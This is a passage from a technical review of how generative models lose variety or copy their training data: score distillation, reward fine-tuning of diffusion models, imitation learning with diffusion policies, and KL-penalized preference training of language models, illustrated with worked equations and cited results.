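3. It changes the object so that its render moves from $x$ toward the denoiser's estimate.

Without guidance, the average direction of movement at noise level $\sigma$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[m(x+\sigma z,\sigma)-x\right]$$

where $z$ is random noise. A denoiser's estimate points toward more typical images, so $x$ climbs until the average log-density of its noisy versions stops rising. The procedure therefore seeks a peak.

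With a perfect denoiser for the training set that contains only −1 and +1, ordinary sampling returns each number half the time. At a noise level of 0.2, score distillation with the same denoiser moves every starting value above zero to +1, whatever noise it draws. At a noise level of 1, it moves every starting value to 0, the average of the two numbers, which is not in the training set. A real run mixes noise levels, so it can produce both repetition and averaging.

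In the low-noise case, the optimizer ends on a training example, as the copying argument predicts. But with real denoisers, researchers report repetition and poor quality, which are not evidence of copying. *Rethinking Score Distillation as a Bridge Between Image Distributions* (2024) explains that the output regresses toward the mean when guidance is weak, and that the method works best with extreme weights of about 100. At that weight, the pixel with estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 would get a target of 10.5. The results are typically oversaturated and too smooth. The paper attributes this to the estimate made without a prompt, which describes the unfinished object poorly.

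*Score Distillation Sampling with Learned Manifold Corrective* (2024) notes that results tend to look very similar even with different random seeds, and suggests that the many steps average out the noise that would have made them differ. Keeping the noise fixed during a run adds variety, but it often makes the original method unstable, and the output can drift toward an image whose only merit is a high score from the judge. Another symptom, named after the two-faced god Janus, is an object with a face on several sides. *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2024) attributes it to the same search for high likelihood. Front views are the most common pictures of many subjects, so the optimization pushes every side of the object toward one.

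### Optimizing a whole distribution

Variational score distillation, from ProlificDreamer, optimizes a distribution of objects instead of a single object. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) gives its objective as the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, from the distribution $q$ of rendered images to the diffusion model's distribution $p$. In practice, the program keeps several objects and trains a second denoiser on their renders. It then moves each render in the direction $m-m'$, where $m'$ is the second denoiser's estimate. When the renders follow $p$, the two estimates are equal and the movement stops.

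The second denoiser helps only if there are enough objects. With one image, a well-trained second denoiser always returns that image, so $m'=x$ and the method reduces to ordinary score distillation. *Repulsive Latent Score Distillation for Solving Inverse Problems* (2024) also notes that adding the second network doesn't necessarily increase diversity. *Diverse Score Distillation* (2024) instead makes the optimization follow the steps of an ordinary sampler. Its method works at a guidance weight of 7.5, which avoids the loss of variety that comes with weights of 50 to 100.

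Distribution matching distillation uses the same difference between two denoisers to train generators that need only one step. The generator receives fresh random noise for each image, so it can in principle match the whole distribution. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) points out that the usual loss is again the reverse KL divergence, which encourages the generator to cover only some of the modes. The paper offers alternatives that give less weight to samples where the original model has low density. The choice of loss should matter less for a generator flexible enough to match the original model closely.

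*Mean-Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking* (2025) instead tries to find the density peaks more accurately. Its results were more realistic than those of ordinary score distillation, so some of the older method's faults probably come from its inaccurate search for peaks rather than from seeking them in the first place. The improvement is hard to reconcile with the cartoons and blank images that Karczewski and colleagues found at very high density. But mean-shift distillation needed heuristics to work with real image models, so it may not have reached the exact peaks.

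### Training the model on a reward

Reward fine-tuning changes the diffusion model so that its ordinary samples score well. The score often comes from an image preference model, such as PickScore or HPSv2. Because pixels are continuous, methods such as DRaFT can pass the score's gradient back through the denoising steps to the network's parameters. DDPO needs only the score, not its gradient. It generates images, treating each denoising step as a decision, and raises the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring images.

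A newer method, GRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The division scales up tiny differences in score, so GRPO keeps pushing the generator toward higher scores even after the images have become similar.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore, rescaled to 0–1, as the reward. It measured variety with the Vendi score and with DreamSim, a measure of how different images look.

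| Training | Reward | Vendi score | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 79.0 | 0.75 |
| DDPO | 0.59 | 39.2 | 0.40 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 36.9 | 0.38 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 43.7 | 0.42 |
| GARDO | 0.62 | 42.1 | 0.46 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 41.4 | 0.45 |
| DRIFT (their method) | 0.92 | 44.9 | 0.57 |

DDPO and GRPO roughly halved the Vendi score, a measure of variety. GRPO also lowered the score of the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 72.7 to 36.2. The sample images repeat similar subjects and compositions. The study didn't compare the outputs with the training images, so it provides no evidence of copying.

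The KL penalty recovered only about a sixth of the lost Vendi score, and it lowered the reward. Liu and colleagues point out one weakness of the penalty, which is that training estimates it from images the model currently generates. Once the model stops drawing calicos, the batches contain no calico images that would reveal the loss.

GARDO applies the KL penalty selectively and gives more weight to images that differ from the rest. DiverseGRPO groups similar images and strengthens the penalty in the early denoising steps. DRIFT generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which removes those with extreme scores. It also adds noise to the prompt's numerical representation during training and gives a capped bonus to images that differ from others in their group.

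DRIFT's advantage in variety is smaller than its DreamSim result suggests, because its training bonus uses DreamSim. On the Vendi score, which it didn't train on, DRIFT barely beat the plain KL penalty and still lost 43% of the original variety. With HPSv2 as the reward, DiverseGRPO kept a higher Vendi score, 48.7 against DRIFT's 45.9. DRIFT's clearer advantage is a much higher reward at about the same variety.

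Nothing in a preference model's training makes it give its highest scores to the image generator's training examples, so the copying argument's premise that scores peak on those examples probably fails here. But if the original generator sometimes reproduces a famous photograph and the preference model scores it highly, fine-tuning will make the generator more likely to produce that copy, along with other high-scoring images. Testing for this would require comparing the generator's outputs with its training set before and after fine-tuning.

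## Copying demonstrations in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule that chooses an action from what a robot or car currently observes, to behave like a demonstrator. Copying can mean three things in this setting. A robot trained on recordings of someone picking up a cup may do the same task with its own movements, which is what developers usually want. It may repeat the recorded movements, much as an image generator outputs a near-copy of a photograph. Or it may keep repeating whatever it did a moment ago, which doesn't reproduce any one recording and often ruins the task.

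### Behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as prediction. Developers split recordings of demonstrations into pairs of an observation $o$ and the action $a$ that followed, then train a policy $\pi$ to raise the average of $\log\pi(a\mid o)$. The policy needs no practice, but it learns only about situations that demonstrators met. A small steering error can take a car somewhere no demonstrator drove, where the policy predicts less accurately, so errors compound.

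Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, added practice and a discriminator. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy acts in a simulated environment, and the program records pairs of states $s$ and actions $a$.
2. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ learns to output values near 1 for the policy's pairs and near 0 for the demonstrator's, the reverse of the usual labels for images.
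3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, with $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward.

A pair with $D=0.9$ earns a reward of 0.11, and one with $D=0.1$ earns 2.3. Reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so the policy can learn to steer back toward situations the demonstrator would be in.

Ho and Ermon tested both methods on simulated control tasks. Each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs, and higher scores are better.

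| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged "cheetah" running | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| One-legged hopping | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Humanoid walking | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Arm reaching for a target | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

Adversarial imitation did far better on the walking and running tasks, but worse at reaching. It also needed a lot of practice, about 75 million state-action pairs for the humanoid. These scores measure whether the policy does the task, not how closely it repeats the recorded movements.

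With an ideal discriminator, the method minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's distribution of state-action pairs and the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching is useless with few demonstrations, because the policy would have to avoid every pair missing from the recordings. This is the copying argument applied to a policy that matches the recordings instead of the demonstrator's real behaviour. Their discriminator had only two hidden layers of 100 units, which probably kept it from singling out each recorded pair.

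### What the discriminator notices

A discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrations and the robot's attempts to tell them apart, including differences unrelated to the task. Suppose people record demonstrations of grasping in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon. The discriminator can recognize the robot's attempts by their shadows. Good and bad grasps then get nearly the same score, so the robot learns little about grasping from the reward. Camera angle, the colour of the gripper and the starting positions of objects can cause the same problem.

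One remedy is to keep the discriminator from using task-irrelevant features. *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016) describes a method for demonstrations filmed from another viewpoint, which learns a representation of the observations that doesn't depend on where they came from. Zolna and colleagues instead required the discriminator to do no better than chance on chosen images, such as opening frames recorded before the task begins. Both methods require developers to know roughly which differences are irrelevant.

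An information bottleneck needs less knowledge of the task. In 2018, Peng and colleagues introduced one that limits how much information the discriminator's internal representation can carry about its input. This makes the discriminator less able to use tiny details to distinguish the demonstrations from the imitator's behavior, but such details can matter, as when a peg has to fit a hole.

In 2021 Peng and colleagues introduced adversarial motion priors for animated characters. A discriminator rewards natural movement, while a separate reward makes the character do a task. The discriminator receives only short transitions between moments, so a character can join pieces of several recordings into a sequence nobody performed. But the researchers warned that with a large and varied set of recordings, the character tends to imitate only a few of them. Because the discriminator judges one transition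 at a time, it has little evidence that other movements are missing, and the task reward favours the movements that work best for the task.

Adversarial motion priors use a gradient penalty, which penalizes steep changes in the discriminator's score near the recorded movements. This stabilizes training and should flatten narrow peaks around individual recordings, but it doesn't reward variety. A 2022 successor gives the policy a random "skill" code and rewards movements from which another network can recover the code. The policy then has to produce distinguishable movements for different codes, which counters the collapse more directly.

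Developers have also begun to use adversarial imitation for language models. In late 2025 Ye and colleagues at Microsoft trained a smaller model against a discriminator that learned to tell its answers from those of GPT-5. A model trained in the ordinary way on GPT-5's answers shared more short word sequences with GPT-5 but got lower ratings. Training against a discriminator may therefore reduce word-for-word imitation here, as it seemed to reduce copying in image GANs, though shared short sequences are weak evidence of copying.

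### Passing a tree on the left or the right

Textbooks say that forward KL averages over demonstrators while reverse KL picks one. Consider drivers who pass a tree by steering one metre to the left or right of its centre, equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Cloning by maximum likelihood minimizes forward KL, adversarial imitation minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), and the usual penalty toward a reference policy is a reverse KL. For three possible policies, the divergences are as follows (lower is better):

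| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wide bell curve centred on the tree | 1.6 | 18.2 | 0.40 |
| Always right, with the drivers' precision | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| Left or right, half the time each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy can represent only one bell curve, the textbook claim holds. Minimizing forward KL produces the wide curve, which would hit a metre-wide tree 38% of the time even if the car had no width. Minimizing reverse KL or JS produces a policy that always goes right. As with image generators, the choice of divergence matters much less for a policy flexible enough to represent both sides. Cloning with a squared error does worst, because its ideal output is the average of the demonstrations, which points straight at the tree.

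Robot developers often cite this problem as the reason to use a diffusion policy, a diffusion model that generates a short sequence of actions instead of an image. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks by comparing ordinary regression with flow policies, close relatives of diffusion policies, using the same network designs. On artificial data with two actions for the same situation, regression predicted an action between them, while the flow policy learned both. But the two methods did about equally well on most of the benchmarks, and flow policies did better mainly on tasks that need precision.

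They also replaced the flow policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples. Averaging would make a policy that sampled paths on both sides of the tree crash into it, but success on three robot tasks fell by only two to four percentage points. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the policy always went to the same side from a symmetrical position.

The likely reason is that robots almost never see exactly the same thing twice. If one driver approaches at 30.1 km/h and goes left, and another approaches at 30.2 km/h and goes right, a network can learn to switch sides between those speeds without ever having to represent both options at the same speed. In a kitchen task, regression policies completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow policies did, because small differences between runs led to different choices. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative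 Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) also found few real choices in standard benchmarks, and regression remained competitive.

With few recordings, a flexible policy may store one recorded action for each situation, rather than averaging the demonstrators or following one of them throughout. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, using an artificial task with four acceptable kinds of action. They kept the dataset at 1,000 observation-action pairs but varied the number of actions recorded for each observation. With one action per observation, the policy repeated that action and missed the other three kinds. With 100 actions per observation, it used all four about equally.

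Both policies still produced near-copies of recorded actions, so more actions per observation restored variety without removing copying. With 100,000 pairs, even the policy with one action per observation covered all four kinds and almost never reproduced a recorded action, much as image generators stop copying when they have enough data.

Chew Chia and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck. In one example with four possible grasps, ten samples from the ordinary policy all used the same grasp, while ten from the new policy covered three. Recording several actions from the same state took about 30 times as much computation. It also works only if the demonstrator can return to that state, which rules out cases such as a human driver approaching the same tree 100 times at exactly 30.1 km/h.

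### A table of stored actions

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that diffusion policies trained on small datasets are in effect lookup tables. Such a policy typically has more than 100 million parameters but trains on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. They trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, with one demonstration for each cup position, and measured replay with the score

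$$S=1-\frac{d(r,t_1)}{d(t_1,t_2)}$$

where $r$ is the robot's movement, $t_1$ the nearest recorded movement, $t_2$ the second nearest and $d$ the average distance between matching points. Exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between two recordings scores 0.5.

When the cup was in a recorded position, scores were close to 1. When it was between recorded positions, the robot followed one of the nearby recordings instead of blending them. When He et al. replaced the fixed camera's view with a photograph of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced a movement very close to a recorded one.

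They then built an explicit table. A small network compared the current camera images with those in the recordings, and the robot performed the action sequence stored with the closest match. Both the table and the diffusion policy succeeded every time at the recorded cup positions. The table took about 0.009 seconds per decision and 45.5 megabytes of storage, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes. A cruder table that compared raw pixels always found the right recording but completed the task only 63% of the time.

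This is strong evidence of replay in one cup-grasping task with very few recordings, but the score can hide useful adjustments. If two recorded movements are five centimetres apart and the robot departs from one by five millimetres, the score is still 0.9. That difference may not matter when grasping a cup, but it could affect whether a peg goes into a hole.

Pan and colleagues raise a related objection based on Tool-Hang, a task in which a robot assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. A policy that blends the actions of the five nearest recorded states succeeded at most 12% of the time, while flow policies succeeded 68% to 86% of the time, depending on the network. Simple retrieval clearly can't explain the flow policies' success, but a better lookup method still might, because the nearest raw states may not be the most relevant recordings.

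Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, offer a more informative comparison. They adapt the perfect denoiser, which averages training images, to recorded actions. For a noisy action $a$ and a current observation $o$, recording $i$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-a_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert o-o_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

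where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $h$ sets how similar two observations must be to count as the same situation. In practice, they first convert observations to a suitable scale.

Suppose one driver went left in situation 0 and another went right in situation 1, and the car is now in situation 0.4. At $h=0.1$, the left turn is about 22,000 times as likely as the right. At $h=1$, the car goes left only 52% of the time. Widening $h$ restores variety, but every output is still a recorded action. To get new actions, Mishra and Manchester also smooth the denoiser over slightly different noisy actions, which lets it generate blends of recorded ones. Too much smoothing would blend the left and right turns and steer the car back toward the tree.

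The table gives success rates on three simulated tasks. Square requires fitting a nut onto a peg, and Transport requires passing an object between two arms.

| Task | Nearest recorded action | Smoothed formula | Trained diffusion policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 14% | 80% | 89–93% |
| Transport | 1% | 59% | 82–84% |
| Tool-Hang | 7% | 20% | 30–87% |

Blending recorded actions accounts for much of the success on Square and Transport, while replaying only the nearest one accounts for very little. On Tool-Hang, the better of two trained networks did something the blending formula couldn't. Where recordings are sparse, though, the formula also reverts to the nearest action. The idea that diffusion policies work by looking up recorded actions therefore fits small datasets and forgiving tasks better than it fits these policies in general.

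### Repeating the last action

A policy can also learn to copy its own previous action. If a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 100 frames and then driving for 100, predicting "the same as last time" is wrong only once, when the light changes. A policy that uses this rule scores very well on recordings, but when it controls a stationary car, the car may never start.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gives two conditions for this failure: the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time, and the policy can work out the previous action from its recent observations. Two camera frames are often enough, since the change between them reveals the car's speed. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that in many earlier studies, policies with access to past observations performed worse than ones that saw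 only the present. The past observations gave those policies an easy shortcut, which was to copy the previous action.

A driver may need to remember a pedestrian who has disappeared behind a van, so removing all information about the past isn't a good solution. The 2020 study instead trained the policy against an adversary so that its internal representation would not reveal the previous action. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) had the part of the network that processes the past predict the change in action rather than the action itself. Repeating the last action then amounts to predicting no change, which doesn't help when the light turns green. They reported that this worked better than earlier remedies in simulated driving and movement tasks.

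Simpler methods make the shortcut harder to learn during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes two of them. One, used in a driving system, hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. The other penalizes a policy for retaining information about past actions.

### Staying close to a cloned policy

Developers can start from a cloned policy and improve it by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for moving away from it. The objective has the same form as the preference-training objective, with the cloned policy $\pi_0$ as the reference. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that this method can fail badly when there are few demonstrations.

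The cloned policy outputs a bell curve over actions, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. It ought to be uncertain in situations that no demonstrator met, but its curve becomes extremely narrow there. If the new policy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty in each dimension is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac{1}{2}$$

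If the means differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. If $\sigma_0$ shrinks to 0.05, the penalty rises to about 97, and the pull toward the cloned mean becomes 100 times as strong. Training then forces the new policy to imitate the cloned policy's guesses in the situations where the demonstrations provide no guidance.

Rudner and colleagues replaced the cloned network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain farther from the data. They used 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps for simulated walking and running, and 25 of 200 steps for tasks with a robot hand. On a door-opening task, the new method reached 90% success within 100,000 interactions, while the next best method needed four times as many.

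To check that uncertainty was the cause, they changed the cloned policy's variance but not its mean. With variances from neural networks, success at opening the door peaked at about 20%, versus nearly 100% with those from the Gaussian process. The network variances already had a minimum value, so preventing them from reaching zero isn't enough. In one running task, a single demonstration worked as well as 15. All of these tests were in simulation, and most used compact descriptions of the robot's state, so they are weaker evidence about policies that work from camera images.

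### When replay is good enough

Repeating a recorded movement is sensible when the current situation closely resembles a recorded one and the task tolerates small errors. A robot that picks up the same part from the same tray doesn't need a new movement. Replay can even handle some change if the robot checks its cameras often and switches to a better recording. An explicit table also makes it possible to measure how far the current view is from every stored one. In the cup experiment, He and colleagues could use this distance to set a threshold beyond which the robot stops, whereas the diffusion policy had no such signal when it was given a picture of a cat.

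Larger models that take camera images and spoken or written instructions can fail when conditions change because they replay movements from training. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model that performed well on the original tasks consistently failed to grasp an object moved from its usual position, and on longer tasks it replayed parts of movements that resembled its training data. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the object named in the instruction, the models still carried out the original task. In *TrajBooster* (2025), a humanoid robot had to pick up a toy from new positions. The version without an extra stage of pretraining stayed closer to the recorded arm movements and succeeded less often, though there were only ten trials.

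More recent models do generalize in some ways. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) found that several models handled objects of new colours and shapes about as well as familiar ones, since the same movement usually still works. But when the training data showed a robot shaking a pepper pot either once or three times, the models did poorly at shaking it twice, because they failed to track how many shakes they had done.

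## Why preference training favours familiar text

Chatbots start out as imitators too. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text from the web, and developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers, which is behavioural cloning with text instead of movements. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that people prefer. This can reduce variety because the objective turns small differences in score into large differences in probability, and because people seem to have some preference for familiar text.

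### The distribution that training aims for

Preference models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(R(y_1)-R(y_2))\right)}$$

A gap of one point means that about 73% of people would choose the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 0.04 points means 51%.

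The training objective, the average score minus the KL penalty, is a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find the best generator, define a target distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $R(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

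$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the generator, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best generator is therefore the target $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $\exp(R/\beta)$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, has the same target but trains the generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model.

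Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the score as evidence that updates it. They also show that without the KL penalty, the best generator gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among answers that tie for first place, because an average can't exceed the highest score. A better preference model doesn't prevent this collapse. Most people don't want a chatbot that can write only one poem, even if training easily finds the best one. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who needs a translation may care only about the best one, but a collapsed model's answers no longer vary to reflect its uncertainty.

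*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, the generator always gives the more popular answer. With the penalty, the result depends on its strength, $\beta$. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the target matches the 51–49 split at $\beta=1$, but shifts to 60–40 at $\beta=0.1$ and 98–2 at $\beta=0.01$.

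The penalty opposes the pressure toward mode collapse but needs careful tuning, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the target gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That conclusion holds only in the strictest sense, because it counts answers with a probability of $10^{-40}$, which no user will ever see.

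### Small gaps and equal scores

The balance between any two answers in the target doesn't depend on the rest, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from this formula that a small difference in score can make one answer far more likely than another. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the answers' scores differ by 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.001, a common setting. The higher-scoring answer becomes $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$, times as likely as the other. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

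When answers earn equal scores, the target keeps their relative frequencies from the reference model. In training on mathematics problems, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the target does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change that ratio.

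GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose randomly between 1 and 2, with the same reward for either. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With equal rewards, the training target keeps the starting model's odds, so training didn't correct the imbalance. That doesn't explain why the other number disappeared, unless the starting model hardly ever chose it. Chance may explain the disappearance. If a few batches happen to contain mostly 1s, training reinforces 1 more often, and a weak penalty does little to reverse this.

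When answers differ in both score and familiarity, $\beta$ determines which one wins. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a familiar answer that scores 0.75 and a better but rarer one that scores 1. The reference model's log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95, so it gives the familiar answer about 6.7 times as often. The two are equally likely in the target when the score advantage divided by $\beta$ cancels the difference in log-probability:

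$$\beta=\frac{1-0.75}{5.95-4.05}\approx0.132$$

| $\beta$ | Odds in the target |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 for the familiar answer |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 for the familiar answer |
| 0.132 | even |
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 1 for the better answer |
| 0.01 | about 11 billion to 1 for the better answer |

The odds stay within 3 to 1 either way only if $\beta$ is between about 0.08 and 0.31. Developers can't rely on staying within such a range, because they normally use one $\beta$ for every prompt and each pair of answers has its own tipping point. A high $\beta$ keeps more of the good answers but also more of the bad ones. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead, so that all good answers become equally likely.

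### Why reversing the penalty doesn't solve the problem

A common explanation is the direction of the KL penalty. The penalty is usually the "mode-seeking" reverse KL divergence, so switching to the "mass-covering" forward KL seems to be the remedy.

This explanation confuses two divergences. The penalty measures how far the generator is from the reference model, whereas the divergence in the rewritten objective measures how far the generator is from the target. If the target favours one answer by 11 billion to 1, a generator that matches it perfectly will too. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, the choice of penalty also changes the target, so a developer can't tell from the textbook labels what the trained model will be like.

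With a forward KL penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the target becomes

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, slightly above the highest score, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with scores 0.1 apart. At $\beta=0.001$, the better one becomes about 200 times as likely as the other. That is far milder than $10^{43}$, so the direction does matter, but a user would still see the other answer only about once in 200 tries. When the scores are equal, forward KL also leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues prove, too, that training with a forward KL penalty generally isn't the same as minimizing forward KL to any fixed target, so the argument for "mass covering" doesn't carry over.

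### A perfect preference model can still lead to collapse

Xiao and colleagues ask whether the trained model would reflect people's preferences if the preference model measured them perfectly. At $\beta=1$, the target's odds for two answers are the odds among people multiplied by the reference model's odds. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges but the reference model suggests oranges nine times as often as apples, the trained model will suggest apples only about 21% of the time. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the reference model favours one answer so strongly that people's preferences hardly matter. Replacing KL with other divergences from the same general family doesn't remove the reference model's influence. Their alternative, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety.

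Raters commonly disagree, often because their tastes differ. Korbak and colleagues cite two early projects in which annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. Matching people's preferences isn't always the goal, though. If 30% of raters get a historical date wrong, the chatbot shouldn't repeat their mistake 30% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see how unevenly real reference models divide probability between two answers. The reference model usually assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the preference model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is the cause, since a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one.

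This explanation weakens their evidence that training suppresses minority views. Suppose a reference model recommends tea half the time, always with the same short sentence, and coffee half the time, with 1,000 equally likely paragraphs. The tea sentence is 1,000 times as probable as any one coffee paragraph, even though the model recommends each drink equally often. If people like all these answers equally, the training target is also evenly split between the drinks. A large difference in probability between two particular strings is therefore normal for a language model and needn't mean that an opinion has disappeared.

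### A reward for familiarity

In the calculations so far, the score itself doesn't depend on how familiar an answer is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it does. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the score into the answer's real usefulness $r(y)$ and a bonus for familiarity, which they measure by the reference model's log-probability:

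$$R(y)=r(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this score into the target gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Both the penalty and the raters now favour familiar answers. If $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent is above one, which sharpens the reference distribution. Among equally useful answers, such as equally funny jokes, sharpening makes the common ones even more common.

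Typicality bias also limits what developers can achieve by weakening the penalty. In the example of the familiar answer and the better one, the better answer wins only if $\alpha+\beta$ is below 0.132. Without any bias, developers can always make the better answer win by lowering $\beta$ far enough, but with an $\alpha$ of 0.2 they cannot, because $\alpha$ alone is above the threshold.

To measure $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness, and calculated how predictable each answer was to two base models, meaning models with no preference training. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model and found that raters tended to judge the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B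 and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in predictability to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. On all 28,283 pairs, with an adjustment for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

In a check of four other preference datasets with five smaller models, the preferred answer was the more predictable one 54% to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate rating for correctness.

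### How much sharpening to expect

At $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6.7, so odds of 2 to 1 become $2^{6.7}$, or about 104 to 1. In the archive, this much sharpening would raise the share of letters opening with "Dear" from 60% to 99% and cut the share opening with "Hi" from 10% to about one in 165,000.

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the fitted $\alpha$ doesn't belong in the formula as it stands. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the fit used the average per token (a word or part of a word). If raters really respond to the average, the exponent for answers of $L$ tokens is

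$$1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta L}$$

The exponent is still 6.7 for one-token answers, but it is only 1.057 for 100-token answers, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 2.08 to 1. Nobody has established which version is closer to what preference models learn, and the two versions lead to very different predictions about long answers.

Another problem is that the fit and $\beta$ use different units. The fit measures how much familiarity changes the odds that one answer gets a higher helpfulness rating than another, whereas $\beta$ is relative to the scores of a particular preference model. If a developer halves every score before training, the effective $\alpha$ halves too. A preference model may also learn only part of the raters' bias.

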